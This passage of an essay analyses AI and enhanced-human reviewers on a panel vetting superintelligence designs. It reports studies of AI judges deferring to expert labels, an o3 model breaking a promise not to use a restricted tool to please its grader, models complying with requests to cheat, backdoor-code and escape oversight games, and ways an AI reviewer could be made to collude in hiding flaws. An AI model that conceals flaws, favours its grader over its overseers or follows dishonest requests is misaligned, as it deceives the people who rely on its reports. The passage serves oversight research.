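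Instructions mattered even more when the model could run programs. Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write and run code, found 29% of the astrophysics errors with the short request and 61% with the long prompt, using the same tools. With the long prompt it wrote and ran 21 Python scripts to check the papers' calculations, and with the short one it wrote none. Even then, it never opened the cited papers, although it could have. Skepthical, which has to fetch and read cited papers, found 47% of the false citations in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 27%.

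That advantage disappeared in machine learning, probably because the models were familiar enough with the literature to recognise a false citation without looking it up. There would be little familiar literature on a new design for a superintelligent system, so the astrophysics result is the better guide. A panel should make its AI reviewers run the important checks, and should confirm from the record that they did.

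On the clean copies, less than 10% of most systems' objections were clearly false. Objections to the mathematics were much less reliable, with 30% false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. An unenhanced reviewer who can't follow the mathematics would struggle to tell which of these are valid, though a computer algebra program can sometimes check them. Skepthical raised 106 objections to the 15 clean astrophysics papers, about seven each. Only about three of the 106 were clearly false, and the rest were either genuine or open to argument. Ordinary papers evidently contain many small problems, so a panel that held up papers for every one would pass almost none.

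Zubeldia and colleagues tested only for localized errors, such as a wrong sign, a wrong total or a misquoted source. They did not test for missing considerations or badly chosen concepts, the flaws that unenhanced reviewers are least likely to notice. AI and unenhanced reviewers could therefore do well on the same parts of a design and leave the same parts unexamined.

The AI reviewers did worse on the withdrawn papers. Teo and colleagues compared the AI reviews with the authors' own explanations of what was wrong. The best system raised a similar problem in 26% of cases and exactly the same one in 16%. Some of the drop from over 70% occurred because the withdrawn papers were mostly mathematics and theoretical physics, while the system was built for machine-learning papers, and because some authors' explanations were too vague to match. Claude Sonnet 4 is also well behind current models.

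Planted errors are probably easier to find than honest mistakes. The rest of the paper was written to fit the correct version, so a reviewer can often find the error by noticing that it disagrees with the text around it. Someone who makes an honest mistake believes it and writes the rest of the paper to agree with it. An enhanced author's mistake would be an honest one, in an argument more carefully built than most.

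The difference affects how reassured a panel can be when an AI reviewer reports no fatal flaw. Suppose one design in five has a fatal flaw, and the reviewer never reports one in a sound design. If the reviewer finds 70% of fatal flaws and reports none in a design, the chance that the design has one drops from 20% to 7%. If it finds only 26% of them, the chance drops to 16%.

### Knowing which errors matter

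A reviewer that lists the fatal flaw as item 30 of 36 still gives the panel little help. Xi and colleagues asked the models to rank the passages they suspected. GPT 5 listed the planted error for 39% of papers, usually among about nine passages, but ranked it first for only 9%. When it found the error, it ranked it first less than a quarter of the time, which is better than a random order, but the other members would usually have to work through several wrong or minor suspicions before reaching the one that mattered.

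Tests on research work point to a similar weakness in newer models. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave six models tasks from its own work and marked the results by the standard it applies to employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met that standard on any task. On research tasks, the models struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans.

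In an earlier round of the same project, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text for their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). A reviewer who made the same mistake with an author's safety experiment might report a faulty test as evidence that the system was safe, or that it was dangerous. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. James Zou, a computer scientist at Stanford University who studies AI peer review, similarly says in Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026) that AI is very good at spotting gaps but that judgement calls still need humans.

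These results are compatible with the Harvard study, because a model can write thorough, accurate comments on someone else's paper and still be poor at deciding what an experiment has shown. Epoch's tasks mostly involved producing work, though, so the results are indirect evidence about reviewing.

The models' preference for their own output is a more specific worry for a panel. If an AI reviewer rates a design partly by how closely it resembles what the model would have written, it may underrate an enhanced author's unfamiliar approach and be too lenient towards a design that another AI system helped to write. Asking the AI reviewer to look for specific errors instead of giving an overall rating would probably reduce this problem, because whether a design contains an error doesn't depend on who wrote it.

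### When the author is abler than the reviewer

Epoch's tasks and the planted errors involved work at a level that human experts could judge. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure what happens when a weaker AI system has to supervise a stronger one. They treated supervision as a game between an overseer and an opponent who tries to get past it, and used the Elo system, which rates chess players, to predict who wins. If the overseer has a rating of G and the opponent a rating of H, the overseer's chance of winning is

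p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer with an equal rating has a 50% chance of winning. That falls to 24% for an overseer 200 points behind and 9% for one 400 points behind.

These ratings measure skill in one particular game, and each model has one rating as overseer and another as opponent. Engels and colleagues wanted to relate them to general ability, g, for which they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two AI answers. They proposed a curve with two plateaus:

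- Up to a threshold g₁, skill stays at a low level L, because the player cannot really play the game.
- Between g₁ and a higher threshold g₂, skill is L + α(g − g₁), so each extra point of general ability adds α points of skill.
- Above g₂, skill stays at a high level U, because the player already does as well as anyone can.

In a simple counting game with a known winning strategy, the models' results roughly followed this shape.

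An author's extra ability gives no advantage over a panel reviewer who has reached the upper plateau, because that reviewer already does the task perfectly. Suppose that, for author and reviewer alike, skill is 800 up to a general ability of 1,000, then rises point for point to 1,200 and stays there. A reviewer with a general ability of 1,000 facing an author at 1,400 is 400 points behind in skill and wins 9% of the time. A reviewer at 1,400 facing an author at 1,800 is also 400 points behind in general ability, but both have a skill of 1,200, so the reviewer wins half the time.

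Engels and colleagues then had models play four games that resemble real supervision problems. The last column gives the overseers' estimated success when the opponent is 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two opposing debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret opponent in a group through discussion | 13.5% |
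| Backdoor Code | Notice that a program contains a harmful hidden function | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The debate figure is less impressive than it looks beside the others, because a judge who chose between the two sides of a single debate by tossing a coin would be right half the time. Debate did have one advantage. On the main set of questions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. This requires at least one debater who genuinely tries to expose the other's errors, and Engels and colleagues note that advanced systems might instead cooperate to deceive the judge. On the example panel, an honest enhanced reviewer who argued against the author could fill that role.

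When models tried to hide code from an overseer, the more capable ones more often wrote a harmful function that worked, but their working functions were no more likely to get past the overseer. The functions were much simpler than real attacks, and people could often spot them easily.

All four success rates in the table are for a chain of supervision, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks the next, until the gap is closed. Every step has to succeed. Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gave the best overall chance of success. A single check across the whole gap was one of the options, so it could not have done better than the rates in the table.

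Whether a chain of checks helps depends on the task. Suppose each point of general ability adds one point of skill at both overseeing and deceiving, and overseers and opponents of equal ability are evenly matched. One check across a 400-point gap then succeeds 9% of the time. Splitting the gap into two 200-point checks lowers the success rate to 6%, because both checks must succeed and each has a 24% chance. If the task gives the overseer a 400-point advantage at equal ability, one check succeeds 50% of the time and the two-check chain 58%. On this model, a panel in which mildly enhanced people check more strongly enhanced ones would benefit from the chain only where checking was already considerably easier than deceiving.

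These 2025 results are for models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now far behind the leading ones. The percentages should not be applied to current systems, and they can't be applied to enhanced people because nobody knows how a gain in human intelligence would translate into points on a chatbot ranking. The idea that the outcome depends on where each side is on the curve for a given task is more likely to last.

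The planted-error tests provide slightly later evidence on the same question. Xi and colleagues had GPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write the errors. GPT 5 was better at finding errors, so it was plausibly the more capable author too. The three models that wrote none of the errors all found a smaller share of GPT 5's. Within ten guesses, DeepSeek Reasoner found 39% of Gemini's errors and 28% of GPT 5's, Grok 4 found 26% and 19%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 25% and 16%. Xi and colleagues point out that GPT 5 may simply have been stricter in removing its own easy errors.

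Reviewers as able as the author also missed errors. Each model discarded those of its own errors that it considered easy, and a fresh copy then looked for the rest, knowing that the paper contained an error. GPT 5 missed 47% of them and Gemini missed 53%. An author who can choose which flaw to include has an advantage over an equally able reviewer, who has to search the whole paper for it. An enhanced author who wanted to deceive the panel would have this advantage as well as greater ability.

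### Above or below an enhanced reviewer

An AI reviewer would probably be cleverer than an enhanced human about some parts of a design but not others.

AI systems are already extremely strong at work that a computer can check. Alpöge found the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, and AI agents have turned long human proofs, such as that of Fermat's Last Theorem, into a form that a computer accepts. The reviewer's intelligence matters little for the final check on such a proof, because the proof checker's kernel gives the same result whoever runs it. This is the clearest case of the upper plateau. An enhanced reviewer might find a more elegant argument than an AI reviewer, but could hardly be better at establishing that a formal proof is valid.

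Open-ended questions require the kind of judgement at which Epoch's models did worse than ordinary employees. Examples are whether an experiment on small systems is evidence about a superintelligent one, and whether "goal" is a useful concept for describing a trained network. Proponents of enhancement expect enhanced people to be best at this kind of judgement. If they are right, and AI reviewers stay near their present level, the enhanced members would be well ahead on the questions that the design's safety most likely depends on.

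The difference between the two kinds of work will probably persist for some time. Developers can train a model on millions of mathematical or programming problems because a computer can check each answer. Nobody has a comparable supply of correct judgements about unfamiliar theories, which was one of Yudkowsky and Soares's objections to having AI solve alignment. But this only slows progress on open-ended work. A lasting limit would be surprising, since the models of 2026 do many things that required human judgement a few years ago.

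Timing matters more than how the reviewers compare today. If reproductive enhancement takes as many decades as Beren expects, and AI development continues at anything like its recent pace, AI reviewers will by then be much more capable than today's, and probably better than enhanced people at most kinds of review. Under Yudkowsky and Soares's plan, AI development would halt first, and AI reviewers would stay near the level they had reached when the halt began. The example panel, whose strongest members are enhanced humans, is therefore much more realistic if such a halt has held for decades.

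### If the AI reviewers are the ablest members

If AI reviewers are far more capable than all the human reviewers, the enhanced humans are in much the same position as the unenhanced ones. Enhanced reviewers can check more of the steps, but on the hardest questions they too would have to accept the AI's conclusions without being able to check them.

Relying on an AI reviewer whose work nobody can check brings back the problem that enhancement was supposed to avoid. Judging a solution may be easier than inventing one, so a useful AI reviewer need not be as capable as the system that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. But the difference may be small when the theory is unfamiliar, because a system that could recognise a wrong choice of concepts could perhaps write much of the theory itself. A panel that trusted it to approve the design would be relying on it almost as much as if it had written the design.

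An AI reviewer's objections would be useful even if nobody trusted its motives. If it gives an example in which the system takes a prohibited action, the other members can run the example to check. They cannot test an approval this way, because an approval amounts to a claim that no such example exists. An untrustworthy AI reviewer could still do harm, for instance by blocking a sound design with so many objections that they took years to investigate, but a false assurance about a superintelligence would be much more dangerous.

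Most likely, AI reviewers will be ahead on proofs, code and calculations, and enhanced humans will be ahead on concepts and interpretation. The panel could then divide the work, but some flaws involve both areas. For example, a formal proof might assume that the system's operators always read its warnings before approving an action. The AI reviewer would confirm that the conclusion follows from this assumption. An enhanced reviewer judging the overall theory might never see the assumption in thousands of lines of formal definitions, and each reviewer could believe that the other had checked it.

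## Deference to the enhanced reviewers

An AI reviewer defers when it assumes that a more capable colleague has already checked a step. It is often right to do so, just as people are often right to rely on doctors and engineers. On a panel, though, deferring can make a member more accurate without improving the panel's verdict, and can even make the verdict worse.

### When deferring helps the member and not the panel

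Suppose an enhanced reviewer judges 95% of designs correctly, an AI reviewer judges 80% correctly, and their errors are independent. Only the AI reviewer is wrong on 19% of designs (0.95 × 0.2), and only the enhanced reviewer is wrong on 4% (0.05 × 0.8), so they disagree on 23%. When they disagree, the enhanced reviewer is right about 83% of the time (19/23). An AI reviewer optimized only for accuracy would therefore adopt the enhanced reviewer's verdict whenever they disagreed, and its accuracy would rise to 95%.

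When the AI reviewer defers to the enhanced reviewer, the panel loses the AI's independent verdict and gains nothing, because it already had the enhanced reviewer's. The enhanced reviewer is wrong on 5% of designs. Working separately, the AI reviewer would catch four-fifths of those mistakes, so both would be wrong on only 1% of designs. If it always defers, it catches none of them, and both are wrong on 5%.

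Deferring to the enhanced reviewer is more tempting when the two reviewers' errors are correlated. At a correlation of 0.3, roughly the level found between humans and AI systems, the enhanced reviewer is right in 92% of disagreements, and an independent AI reviewer catches only 28% of the enhanced reviewer's mistakes. The AI reviewer contributes less in this case, but catching those mistakes is still the main reason to include it on the panel.

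A member can avoid the problem by keeping its belief separate from its report. The AI reviewer may reasonably believe that its colleague is probably right and still report what it found itself. Anyone who has both original verdicts can still follow the enhanced reviewer's, but can't recover a verdict that the AI reviewer has replaced. A member who cannot check a step may also reasonably rely on someone who can, as long as the member says so. Deference does harm when a member drops a finding of its own or presents a borrowed verdict as an independent one. If all four members of the example panel other than the three enhanced reviewers did this, the panel's effective number of reviewers would fall from 2.5 to at most 1.4, the figure for the enhanced reviewers alone.

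So far the enhanced reviewer has been honest. Suppose instead that this reviewer reverses its honest verdict with probability c. Its vote is then right with probability 0.95(1 − c) + 0.05c, or 0.95 − 0.9c. Deferring makes the AI reviewer more accurate only if this exceeds 0.8, so c must be below one in six.

A real colluder would probably lie more selectively. Suppose one design in five is unsafe, and the enhanced reviewer votes to pass a fraction c of the designs they recognise as unsafe but votes honestly on the rest. Their overall accuracy is 0.95 − 0.19c, which stays above the AI reviewer's own 0.8 until c reaches 0.79. An AI reviewer that maximised only its overall accuracy would therefore keep deferring to someone who lied about three-quarters of the unsafe designs they recognised. It would then be right about only 24% of unsafe designs, compared with 80% if it relied on its own findings.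 A good overall record is therefore a poor reason to trust a colleague's votes on unsafe designs.

### How an expert's rank changes an AI's answer

Experiments show that AI models often defer to a person because of their title alone. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 language models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine. After each question they added one line saying, without reasons, that a certain person thought the answer was, for example, B. The person had one of four ranks, which in mathematics ran from high-school student to professor, and the endorsed answer was sometimes wrong.

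The effect was clearest in an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answering medical exam questions:

| Who endorsed the wrong answer | Model's accuracy | Answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 54% | |
| First-year medical student | 52% | 80% |
| Third-year medical student | 51% | 80% |
| Chief medical resident | 45% | 76% |
| Board-certified physician | 19% | 39% |

Most of the drop came at the highest rank, where an enhanced reviewer would be. A wrong suggestion from a student or resident also lowered the model's confidence in its answers, while one from a physician raised it. That would undermine any panel that relies on the AI's verdict when the AI is confident and on a human's otherwise.

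These results should be discounted somewhat. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems probably have. Mammen and colleagues read off the probability each model gave to each answer letter, instead of letting it write out its reasoning. They conclude that reasoning models are as susceptible as others, but those models had little chance to reason in this test. One of them scored only 23% on the mathematics questions without any endorsement. Another model became more accurate even after wrong endorsements, which suggests that some of the baseline scores were unreliable.

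Mammen and colleagues compared a model's internal activity on answers written in the style of a professor and in the style of a high-school student, with no titles attached. Subtracting the difference made the model less susceptible to misleading endorsements from people with titles. This suggests that the model represents an expert's style and an expert's title in related ways. An AI reviewer might therefore defer to an enhanced colleague's prose even if the colleague's name were hidden.

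### Judges that do not mention the label

Asking AI reviewers to explain their verdicts may not reveal deference. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash by having them choose the better of two texts with invented labels, then swapping the labels to see whether the choice changed. Both models preferred texts with a human label to those with an AI label, and those with an AI label to those from an "unknown" source.

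Of these source labels, the expert label had the largest effect on GPT-4o's choices between factual answers. GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when that answer had the expert label and the other had the unknown label, but 44% of the time when the labels were swapped. That is a gap of 18 points, compared with 7 points for a plain human label. The labels never appeared in either model's reasons, which were about clarity, fluency or completeness.

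A larger study, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), extended the test to six judges and more kinds of label. The judges preferred work labelled as human over work labelled as AI by between 6 points (GPT-4o on factual answers) and 45 points (Gemma 3 on short stories), but they mentioned the label in at most 2% of their reasons. They mentioned some other labels more often. Qwen3 mentioned whether an author was "educated" in 76% of its reasons for choosing between factual answers. For stories, it did so in only 13%, although swapping that label moved its choices by 74 points.

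The full order puts experts first, then humans, AI systems and unknown sources. The evidence for putting experts first is thin, because both studies report that result only for GPT-4o on 100 pairs of factual answers. The preference for humans over AI systems is better supported. If it carries over to the example panel, each AI reviewer would give too much weight to the five humans and too little to the other AI reviewer, even on proofs and code, where the other AI might be the best judge on the panel.

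The effect of status on newer models' judgments varies from case to case. Eunna Lee (2026), in *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict*, had six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, mediate a dispute in which a student and a professor each said the other had struck first. One of them had a bruised face and a medical report, while the other claimed a broken foot but had no documents. When the student held the report, the models tended to protect the student. When the professor held the same report, the student's advantage disappeared or reversed. Mediation differs from review because a mediator may want to protect the weaker party. Still, a panel that subtracted a constant to correct for its AI reviewers' deference would probably get the correction wrong.

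### Judges that can check for themselves

The studies discussed so far gave the models little besides the text and the label. An AI reviewer on a real panel could run programs and inspect data, so it might trust its own evidence over a colleague's word. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested this with four AI judges and five sets of tasks. Another AI system had attempted each task, such as moving records into a database or fixing a fault in a program. The judge received a full record of the attempt and tools to run code, query databases and inspect files. Automatic checks established whether the attempt had succeeded.

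Each judge assessed each attempt three times without any outside opinion, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated this with one added sentence saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite conclusion. On every set of tasks, the false note overturned some of each judge's correct verdicts, up to 40%.

In one case the task was to add 200 customer records to a database. The judge counted 200 new rows, spot-checked several and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success. It then marked the work as failed, explaining, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."

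Brown and colleagues had three models, one of which was also among the four judges, compare each overturned verdict with the same judge's work without the note. The two Claude judges found the right answer and then overrode it in 67% and 75% of their harmful changes. The two open-weight judges more often invented evidence or stopped looking too early. The Claude judges were also somewhat more likely to change a correct verdict in runs where they investigated more. Brown and colleagues take this to mean that telling a judge to look harder won't solve the problem. But the conflict between the note and the evidence may have caused the longer investigations, so the correlation doesn't show that extra checking does harm.

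An assertion in the note that the work had a certain fault moved the main judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, far more than an instruction to check for that fault. Assertions had the most effect when they came from a domain expert and sounded certain. A note that named a source but asserted nothing had about the same effect as irrelevant text of the same length. An enhanced reviewer who asks an AI colleague to check step 40 is therefore much less likely to distort the colleague's verdict than one who says step 40 is fine.

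On four of the five sets of tasks, it was easier to persuade the judges to fail good work than to pass bad work. This would be reassuring for a panel whose worst mistake is to pass an unsafe design. The exception was a set of programming tasks in which the flawed work often came with tests it had passed. Brown and colleagues suggest that judges may find it hard to disbelieve a passing test, though they also think the judges may have seen some of these tasks in training. An author who wants a design to pass will supply tests it has passed, so the programming tasks may be a better guide for the panel than the other four sets.

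### What a warning changes

Some of this deference was reasonable. A confident expert is usually worth listening to, and the judges could not have known that the researchers had made the expert contradict them every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 corrected 30% of its mistakes, where the expert's note was right, and gave up 18% of its correct verdicts, where the note was wrong. Brown and colleagues then added a one-line warning that any earlier review might be unreliable and that the judge should reach its own conclusion. With the warning, the model gave up only 5% of its correct verdicts, but it also corrected only 12% of its mistakes.

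Applying these rates to the earlier example shows why the warning could still be worthwhile. Assume again that the AI reviewer alone is right 80% of the time and the enhanced reviewer 95%, that their errors are independent, and that the AI reviewer changes its verdict only when they disagree.

| What the AI reviewer does | Its own accuracy | Enhanced reviewer's mistakes it catches |
|---|---|---|
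| Never sees the enhanced reviewer's verdict | 80% | 80% |
| Sees it, with a warning | 82% | 76% |
| Sees it, without a warning | 85% | 66% |
| Always defers | 95% | 0% |

Someone who evaluated the AI reviewer alone would remove the warning, because the reviewer's accuracy would rise from 82% to 85%, but someone who evaluated the panel would keep it. The exact figures would differ for other models, and the warning may work less well against influences its writer did not foresee. But the two columns will move in opposite directions whenever the enhanced reviewer is much more accurate than the AI reviewer.

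### How training might teach deference

The simplest explanation for these results is that models learn from text in which experts are usually right, so a model that follows experts will usually be right too. Another possible cause is reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model trained this way may learn to do the task well or to work out what the grader will score highly, and the two look the same as long as the grader rewards good work.

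Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether models put their grader's wishes above their users' by changing what the models believed about those wishes. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents such as news articles and textbook pages. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one way of writing code and the users preferred another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. If each copy then followed its own grader, the size of the difference between their code showed how far the grader's wishes outweighed the users'. A single copy would not have been enough, because it might have picked up a style from reading about it often.

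The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of reinforcement learning. Later versions sided more with the grader on average across a range of coding tasks. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and company leaders, the model's preference between them changed much less during training. The model was therefore becoming more responsive to graders specifically, not to authority in general.

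The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports more worrying results from a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, which it needed to finish its task. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. A late version broke it 87% and 9% of the time, respectively. A supervisor who saw only the 9% figure would have thought the late version more honest than the early one.

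These versions had received no safety training, o3 is well behind current models, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. The graders were automated, and the researchers did not test whether a model that tracks its grader also defers to people with impressive titles. But the study is direct evidence about one risk that would arise if the enhanced staff graded the AI reviewers during training.

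Suppose an AI reviewer is trained on thousands of practice reviews marked by enhanced staff, who are right about 95% of them. It would score 95% by always giving the true verdict and 100% by always predicting the staff's verdict. Training would therefore penalise it for being right in the 5% of cases that the staff got wrong, which are exactly the cases in which the panel needs it to disagree. The AI reviewer could then reproduce the staff's blind spots even if it never saw their votes, and the shared errors would look like independent agreement.

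Unenhanced graders would make different mistakes from enhanced ones, but they cannot fully follow the hardest work, so the AI reviewer might learn to write whatever sounds convincing to them. Work with planted flaws has a right answer that does not depend on anyone's opinion, but planted flaws are probably easier to find than unintentional ones. A mixture seems best, with as much of the training as possible based on known answers.

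The panel could also test for the problem with the same method, which Højmark and colleagues think would work for other dispositions. One copy of the AI reviewer would learn from invented documents that the enhanced graders favour a certain type of design and the panel's rules forbid it, and another copy would learn the reverse. If the copies then judged the same design differently, each as its graders would, the panel would know that the AI reviewer was following its graders over the rules.

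### Junior and senior reviewers

Unenhanced members may defer for more familiar reasons, such as respect or the wish to avoid arguing with someone much cleverer. The closest evidence comes from UAI 2022, an artificial intelligence conference whose reviewers discussed each paper in an online forum after writing their own reviews. Rastogi, Song and colleagues (2024), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other*, randomly assigned papers and reviewers to two groups, only one of which let reviewers see the names of the others discussing the paper.

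In each group, 242 papers had at least one senior reviewer, such as a professor, and at least one junior reviewer (a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher). With names visible, a senior reviewer's score before the discussion was closest to the final decision for 50% of these papers and a junior reviewer's for 25%, with ties on the rest. With names hidden, the figures were 40% and 29%. A difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if hiding names had no effect.

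The senior editors who oversaw the discussions could see the names in both groups, so the difference probably arose in the discussion itself. Juniors posted about as often in both groups, so it doesn't seem to have come from them keeping quiet. Seniors posted somewhat less when names were visible, perhaps because they needed fewer words to win an argument.

Rastogi and colleagues describe the differences as small, and the trial did not measure whether the decisions were better. The professors may have been right more often, in which case hiding their names could have made some decisions worse. The ability gap between a professor and a good postdoctoral researcher is also slight compared with the one on the example panel, so enhanced reviewers might have much more influence than the professors did. Hiding their identities would be harder too. Some survey respondents said well-known researchers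 had revealed themselves in anonymous discussions to get their way, and an enhanced reviewer might give themselves away just by following the argument.

Reviewers change their minds even when they don't know anyone's rank. Rastogi and colleagues cite an experiment by Teplitskiy and colleagues in which reviewers who saw invented scores from other reviewers changed their own scores 47% of the time. They lowered 64% of high scores but raised only 24% of low ones. Like most of the AI judges, they were easier to persuade that work was bad than that it was good. The AI reviewers of conference papers described earlier also moved closer to agreement after reading each other's reviews. However, another trial that Rastogi and colleagues cite found no sign that reviewers follow whoever speaks first.

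### When people follow the weaker partner

Laboratory experiments with pairs of people show the opposite mistake. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) showed two people two very brief displays of striped patches. One patch in one display had slightly higher contrast than the rest, and each person had to say which display contained it. If they disagreed, they talked until they settled on a joint answer.

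Each person's sensitivity, s, measures how sharply their answers improve as the contrast increases. If partners share only how confident they are, and go with whoever is more confident, the best sensitivity a pair can reach is

s_pair = (s₁ + s₂)/√2

Two partners who each have a sensitivity of 1 would reach 1.41 together. If one has a sensitivity of 1 and the other 0.3, the pair reaches only 0.92, so the stronger partner would do better alone. The pair beats its better member only if the weaker one's sensitivity is more than about 41% (√2 − 1) of the stronger one's.

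The results fitted this formula well. In 15 pairs whose members had similar ability, the pair was more sensitive than its better member. With 11 other pairs, the researchers secretly blurred one partner's display on some trials. When the weaker member's sensitivity was below about 40% of the stronger one's, most pairs did worse than the stronger member alone. In further experiments, pairs gained only if the partners could talk, but they did not need to be told whether their answers were right.

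Unequal pairs fail because a feeling of confidence mixes up the strength of the evidence with the precision of the person judging it. According to *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, people seem to communicate the strength of what they saw divided by how noisy their perception is. Suppose an enhanced reviewer has evidence of strength 2, with a typical error of 1, that a step is sound. An unenhanced reviewer has evidence of strength 9, with a typical error of 4, that it isn't. Their confidence levels are 2 and 2.25, so the pair sides with the unenhanced reviewer. If they shared both numbers, they could divide each strength by the square of its error, and the pair would side with the enhanced reviewer by 2 to 0.56. Partners who share their evidence this way reach a sensitivity of √(s₁² + s₂²), where s₁ and s₂ are their individual sensitivities, which always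 exceeds that of the better partner alone.

People also misjudge how much weight to give each other's opinions. In later experiments in Denmark, Iran and China, partners weighted each other's opinions almost equally whatever their abilities, even when the researchers told them who was better or paid them for joint accuracy. Stronger partners listened too much and weaker partners too little, a pattern that *Oxytocin Effect on Collective Decision Making* also describes. The review *Making better decisions in groups* suggests that treating everyone as equal may help people avoid conflict or share responsibility for hard decisions.

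This could make a panel less accurate. If a reviewer who is right 95% of the time and one who is right 80% of the time gave their opinions equal weight, and so settled each disagreement at random, together they would be right 87.5% of the time. An enhanced reviewer who had found a real flaw might let a confident but mistaken colleague talk them out of it.

It is hard to say which mistake would be more common. The people in the pair experiments had no titles, and no reputations to defend when judging striped patches. Enhanced reviewers would have an obvious and probably well-known advantage, which makes excessive deference more likely than it was in the laboratory. Enhanced reviewers might still give way on small points out of politeness, and an error on a small point can make a safety argument fail.

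The way members communicate can reduce the damage from unequal ability. *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* describes experiments in which unequal pairs no longer did worse than their better member when they expressed confidence on a fixed non-verbal scale instead of talking. Equal pairs, however, gained less from the scale than from free conversation. The scale might therefore suit exchanges between enhanced and unenhanced members. The three enhanced reviewers would learn more from talking to one another, but talking would also make it easier for them to collude.

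## Collusion between enhanced humans and AI reviewers

If enhanced reviewers are colluding and need one more vote, asking an unenhanced colleague for it could expose them. An AI reviewer might do as they ask, or one of them might have set it up before the panel met to favour the design.

### How collusion differs from deference

An AI reviewer that defers to a colleague drops its own finding because it trusts the colleague's judgement. In human-AI collusion, the AI reviewer either deliberately conceals a flaw or does not report it because someone built or instructed it not to report flaws of that kind. The second case counts as collusion even if the AI system has no aims, because the person who configured it knows that the verdict is false.

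Remedies for deference may do nothing about collusion. An AI reviewer can't defer to colleagues' verdicts it never sees, but if somebody has configured it to overlook a flaw, it will do so just as reliably without seeing them. Brown and colleagues found that warning a judge about unreliable earlier reviews reduces deference, but such a warning would give a colluding reviewer no new information.

An AI reviewer could come to take part in a scheme by four routes:

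| Route | Who starts it | What that party needs | Does the AI reviewer know of the flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A direct request | A panel member | A way to send it messages | Usually |
| Text in the submitted work | The author | Files that the AI reviewer will read | Not necessarily |
| An instilled loyalty | Whoever trains or configures it | Control of its training or standing instructions | Not necessarily |
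| A shared interest | The AI system itself | Nothing from anyone else | Yes |

### Direct requests to cheat

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments, with more than 8,000 participants, that tested whether people ask machines to cheat and whether the machines do it.

Most of the experiments used a die-roll task. A participant rolls a die in private ten times, reports each result, and earns one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2, and so on. Nobody can check the reports. In the first study, which had 597 participants, 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest. The others had a machine report for them. About 75% were honest if they had to give the machine an explicit rule for each possible roll, and about 50% if they chose the example data that trained it. Only about 15% were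 honest if they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results.

In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, which the researchers gave to 975 human agents and to AI models. The human agents could earn a bonus by following the instructions. A fourth study repeated this with tax reporting. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then declared their income and paid 35% of the declared amount to the Red Cross.

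Humans and machines both nearly always followed honest instructions. They differed when the instructions asked for as much cheating as possible. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary from the institute that led the research, compares the human agents with GPT-4:

| Task | Humans who carried out fully dishonest instructions | GPT-4 |
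|---|---|---|
| Die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Taxes | 26% | 61% |

The researchers also gave the fully dishonest die-roll instructions to newer models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time.

Köbis and colleagues then tried three guardrails: a general appeal to fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a ban on misreporting. They tested each one both in the model's standing instructions and at the end of the user's message. The ban at the end of the user's message worked best in both tasks. GPT-4 mostly refused to cheat in the die-roll task under all six combinations, but the newer models were harder to restrain. In the tax task, the statement that misreporting is dishonest had no clear effect when placed in the standing instructions.

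A panel could easily add such a ban, since it knows exactly which act to forbid. But the AI reviewer has to receive the ban along with the request, and a colluder who controls the reviewer's messages would leave the ban out.

The stakes in these experiments were a few cents, and Köbis and colleagues point out that neither task involved collusion. The models complied less often with requests to evade tax than with requests to lie about dice, perhaps because tax evasion is a more familiar wrong. They might also be more reluctant to certify an unsafe superintelligence. But the participants were quite open about asking the models to cheat. An enhanced reviewer would be better at making a dishonest request sound reasonable, for example by arguing that a flaw is outside the panel's remit.

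### Whether newer models still comply

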